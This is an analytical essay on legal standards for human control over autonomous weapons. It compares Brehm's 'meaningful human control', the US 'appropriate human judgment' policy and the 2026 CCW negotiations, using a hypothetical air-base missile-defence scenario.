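Some supporters of autonomous weapons suggest programming them partly from an analysis of the "pattern of life" in an area, so that a weapon would select people whose behaviour resembles that of fighters. This is a form of profiling, in which a person is attacked because of a prediction based on what other people did. Courts have objected to much milder forms of profiling. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched databases for hidden terrorists by age, faith, country of birth and student status, which affected between 200,000 and 300,000 people. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that a general terrorist threat could not justify such a search, and that the police needed facts pointing to a concrete danger.

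The second ground is dignity. Brehm compares automated targeting with mandatory death sentences, which several courts have struck down because they prevent anyone from considering the individual. In 1976 the US Supreme Court objected that such sentences treat people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". Brehm also argues that whoever sets a weapon's tolerance for error accepts in advance that a certain share of the people it hits will be the wrong ones. The comparison with death sentences works better for policing than for war, since soldiers do not kill enemy combatants as a punishment and may lawfully target them by category.

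The third ground, remedy, is probably the strongest because it also applies in war. Even then, when state agents kill someone, human rights law requires an investigation that can establish whether the force was justified. An investigation cannot establish this if nobody can reconstruct why the weapon fired, so Brehm concludes that using such a weapon would itself seem to violate the right to life. She adds, by analogy with rulings on secret surveillance, that people living within range of a sentry system should arguably be able to challenge its deployment before it shoots anyone.

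A recording of the sensor data would help an investigator but would not be enough. It might show that the gun matched a shape to its target parameters with a score of 0.93 without showing why the shape was a lawful target. Machine learning makes this harder, because its common methods are not designed to produce causal explanations. Soldiers also give poor explanations, and sometimes false ones, but an investigator can question them and compare their answers with other evidence.

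### The freedom not to shoot

Most of these requirements exist to make sure people comply with the law. Shany and Shereshevsky ask what would be wrong with an autonomous weapon that obeyed the rules of war better than soldiers do. They start from the fact that humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. They retell George Orwell's story of fighting in the Spanish Civil War, when an enemy soldier ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it. An autonomous weapon would fire every time the law allowed, so the man would have had no chance of being spared.

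Brehm considers it part of human dignity that someone can still choose to hold back and that the person targeted can still hope to be spared. Whether the soldier acts out of pity or on a whim does not matter to her. Since humanitarian law does not address this, she argues that human rights law should govern it even on the battlefield, though she admits that states may not agree.

They accept that weapons which dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering might justify giving up this choice, and that their argument would be weaker against a machine designed to show restraint. They define meaningful human control narrowly, as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging the target. This definition excludes the commander's choice to deploy the weapon, which critics could obviously point to in reply.

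This standard is stricter than Brehm's in one respect and looser in another. Suppose soldiers at the embattled base check their gun every few minutes, and it fires between two checks. They might satisfy Brehm's standard for hostilities, but they would fail Shany and Shereshevsky's, because nobody could have stopped that shot. Now suppose an operator has to approve every shot and always does what the computer recommends. Shany and Shereshevsky are concerned with the formal ability to refuse, which this operator still has. Brehm would want to know whether the operator understood enough to judge that the shot was lawful.

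## Choosing between "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment"

The United States had a written policy on autonomous weapons before Article 36 published the phrase "meaningful human control", and it has preferred its own wording ever since. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator.

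Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The main exception is for supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, so long as the targets are objects and not people.

"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible because, as the United States argued in a 2018 working paper for the CCW expert group, no single level of judgment suits every context. The United States also warned that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment if they approved whatever the computer recommended. Article 36 had made the same point about an operator who fires whenever a light comes on, so the two standards agree on that case. They differ on when people must judge, what the judgment must cover and who decides whether it was good enough.

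### An early attempt to define "meaningful"

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to explain what Article 36's phrase means. They feared that without a definition it would at best shift the debate to "what is meaningful?" Both have links to the rival standard. Paul Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 Directive, and Michael Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that oversaw its 2023 revision.

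They started from weapons already in use. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and knows only what sensors and computers report. Computers then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful human control, so in their view a person need not see the target or steer the weapon. They proposed three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
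- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed force has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre also distinguished two reasons for wanting such a standard. Some people see it as a way to ensure that weapons can comply with existing law. Others see it as an additional rule that could make a weapon unlawful even if it met all the existing ones. Brehm's definition mainly fits the first view, because she asks whether people can assess and secure compliance with the law. But her argument that a targeted person should be able to hope for mercy goes beyond the existing rules of war.

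The three components suit the pilot well because the strike soon follows the decision, but they do not specify how long a decision remains valid.

### Four hours on automatic

Suppose an officer switches an air base's missile defences to automatic at two in the morning and plans to switch them off at six. The system will fire at anything that flies towards the base, comes within 20 kilometres and does not identify itself. Two operators watch the screens and can suspend automatic mode.

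| | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control, as Brehm reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must judge? | Commanders and operators, with a system built to let them | The people who launch and supervise each attack |
| When? | At whatever points suit the context, which may mean only at activation | Before activation, then continuously or at frequent intervals |
| About what? | Whether this use of force is lawful and within their orders | Whether each attack is lawful in the circumstances at the time |
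| What if things change? | The system must stop or ask if it cannot keep to the intended time and area | People must notice and adjust or call off the attack |

At four o'clock, a storm forces a medical plane to divert towards the base. The transponder that would identify the plane is broken. At two o'clock, the officer had good reason to think the sky would be empty. The system is operating within its set time and area, so nothing triggers it to stop or request human input.

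At the CCW expert group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Singapore objected to a proposal that users should be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said that air defences may have only seconds to respond, so a person could not intervene meaningfully (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

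That is true of a missile flying at one kilometre per second, which crosses the last 20 kilometres in 20 seconds. But the medical plane, at 400 kilometres an hour, takes three minutes. If air traffic controllers warn the base when the plane is 100 kilometres away, the operators have 15 minutes. They also need some way to tell the plane from an attack drone, which may fly just as slowly. A telephone line to the controllers might be enough.

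Brehm's standard requires someone to keep checking whether the assumptions made at two o'clock still hold, but it does not require anyone to veto a shot in those 20 seconds. The ICRC drew a similar distinction at the same session. In its view, people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon.

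Judgment at deployment can be enough for a brief attack in well-understood conditions, but it is a poor basis for four hours in which aircraft may divert. An American commander could arrange the telephone line and have the operators review the situation every few minutes, which would largely satisfy both standards. The weakness of the American standard is that a commander who did neither might also call the level of judgment appropriate.

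### Why Brehm wanted an explicit duty

Brehm attaches little importance to the adjective. In her 2017 study she lists "meaningful", "appropriate" and "effective" control side by side. She nevertheless concludes that an explicit legal requirement of meaningful human control would help, because new practice can change what old rules mean without changing their form.

At the air base, the period covered by a single judgement could grow from four hours to four days and then to a month, even with the rule that commanders must judge each attack still in force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it establishes the parties' agreement, so a practice that no state challenges may eventually affect the law. The American standard could drift even more easily, because the department that uses the weapons also decides what is appropriate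 and can rewrite the Directive.

According to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient. If the law already requires everything Brehm asks for, a new rule would only clarify it, but specialists disagree about the very points she wants to settle, such as how long one attack can last and what "constant care" requires of a commander after launch.

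A better objection is that armed forces could stretch the word "meaningful" in a new rule as easily as they could stretch "attack". A weak rule might be worse than none if it gave official approval to a single judgement made when the weapon is activated. Brehm's case is therefore strongest for a duty that comes with limits on duration, area and targets, because a limit such as "one hour" is harder to reinterpret than "meaningful".

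### Where the same limits reappear

Three years after Brehm's study, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report on what human control involves in practice. The report observed that "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgement" and similar phrases all recognise a need for some human control over force in specific attacks. The proposals differ on how and when people should exercise that control. Under the report's legal test, users need "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects and must be able to limit them as humanitarian law requires.

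Boulanin and colleagues sorted control into three types of measure. The first restricts the weapon's use, including its targets, its tasks, and where and how long it operates, and provides for switching it off. The second controls the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out while the weapon is active. The third lets people supervise the weapon and intervene. At the air base, these could be the six o'clock cut-off, a closed airspace and the two operators. The third measure is needed because closing the airspace does not keep out the medical plane.

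Brehm had already discussed all three categories, including the need to keep people out of a sentry system's range. She was also one of the report's five peer reviewers, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 attended the workshop behind it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore had her comments, but they also drew on proposals from governments, other researchers and the ICRC itself, so this doesn't establish that any of the categories came from her.

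The ICRC went further in May 2021, when it called for binding rules. It wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to rule out using any autonomous weapon against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces use them. It also proposed requiring effective human supervision and timely intervention. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) was still asking for a ban on systems that target people.

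The ICRC's proposal is stricter than Brehm's 2017 position in one respect, because it would entirely exclude weapons whose target parameters match human bodies. Brehm was much more doubtful about such parameters than about ones that match tanks, but she analysed the conditions for using these weapons in hostilities.

### What states agreed in 2026

The CCW expert group spent 2024 to 2026 trying to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, and its draft changed the term for the human role several times. Article 36 (2024) treated the summer 2024 draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", as an alternative to "meaningful human control". By February 2025 the draft used "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Article 36 (2025) insisted that states keep the link between this control and compliance with international law.

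During the last session, delegates discussed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Israel's delegate welcomed the change, saying that the old phrase suggested continuing human control over a weapon's operation, whereas people might exercise judgment through its design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one, because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

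Delegates also argued over the practical measures in the draft. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC wanted every measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It also pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration.

The ICRC also asked states to restore two limits from earlier drafts, one on the number of engagements and one confining the weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, while a farmhouse becomes a military objective only if, say, soldiers fire from it. The soldiers may have left by the time the weapon strikes, so a weapon that attacks farmhouses is much more likely to hit a civilian home.

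The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari called it a significant diplomatic breakthrough but found that its description of the weapons left key questions open. The description covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In a network, the sensor that finds the target and the computer that validates it may change from one strike to the next. An officer who activates such a network may not know which components will be involved, making its effects harder to foresee.

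The phrase "control and human judgment" appears to have stayed in the final report, since Turkey stated for the record how it interprets the phrase wherever it appears there. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. If other states read it the same way, the phrase will do little to prevent the drift that worries Brehm.

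In November the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with these elements. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. After a week of talks, states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

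Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, described the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold wrote that a text on the screen at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The explicit duty that Brehm called for in 2017 therefore still does not exist.

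### Is "meaningful" the problem?

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026), a writer on military technology, blames much of the stalemate on the word "meaningful", which he argues is too vague to be of practical use. Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who writes the targeting code exercises part of the control. He proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted and makes a deliberate judgement.

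The negotiating record only modestly supports this diagnosis. By 2024 the draft already used "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful", and according to Løvold, the talks in November broke down over whether to negotiate binding rules at all. States have also agreed on vague words before, such as "excessive" in the proportionality rule. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch treated the choice between "meaningful human control" and the draft's phrase as less important than describing what people must do.

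Brehm's limits address part of the criticism. An assessor doesn't need to define "meaningful" to find out how long the air defences were on automatic, what they could fire at, and who was checking the sky. But she gives no maximum duration or area, and neither did the draft that the ICRC defended, so two honest assessors could still disagree about whether four hours was too long.

Holland Michel's second complaint, that "meaningful" is too passive, is harder to dismiss. A user may have a kill switch and never think of using it. Brehm's definition refers to people's opportunity and capacity to assess compliance, and a bored operator might have both. She partly addresses this problem by also demanding active and constant control during hostilities. Even so, an investigator would do well to ask Holland Michel's questions about whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted the machine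 uncritically. His own word, "mindful", has a drawback, because he says that a mindful act cannot be rushed. Requiring a mindful decision for each interception would rule out most missile defence, while requiring one only for activation would leave the medical plane in danger.

### Commanders and designers

Another objection is that focusing on the operator distracts from everyone who shaped the choice earlier. The United Kingdom warned the expert group that focusing on one point in a weapon's life could miss other kinds of governance and control. This objection to Brehm is weak where commanders are concerned, because her limits on area, duration and targets are mostly decisions that a commander makes before an operator takes the controls.

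Brehm's limits mostly restrict what users do with the weapon they receive, but designers choose which sensor readings count as a match, what appears on the screen and how many seconds users have to veto an attack. Her demand that people be able to explain a targeting decision affects designers indirectly, because nobody can explain a decision if the software keeps no usable record of how it reached its result. Horowitz and Scharre's third component and the American Directive are more useful here because they cover design, testing and training directly.

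States' new text has a similar gap. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) found that the expert group's framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. They recommend stronger technical standards and a fresh legal review whenever someone materially modifies a system. At the air base, such a review might have caught, months before the storm, a software update that made the system treat every silent transponder as hostile.
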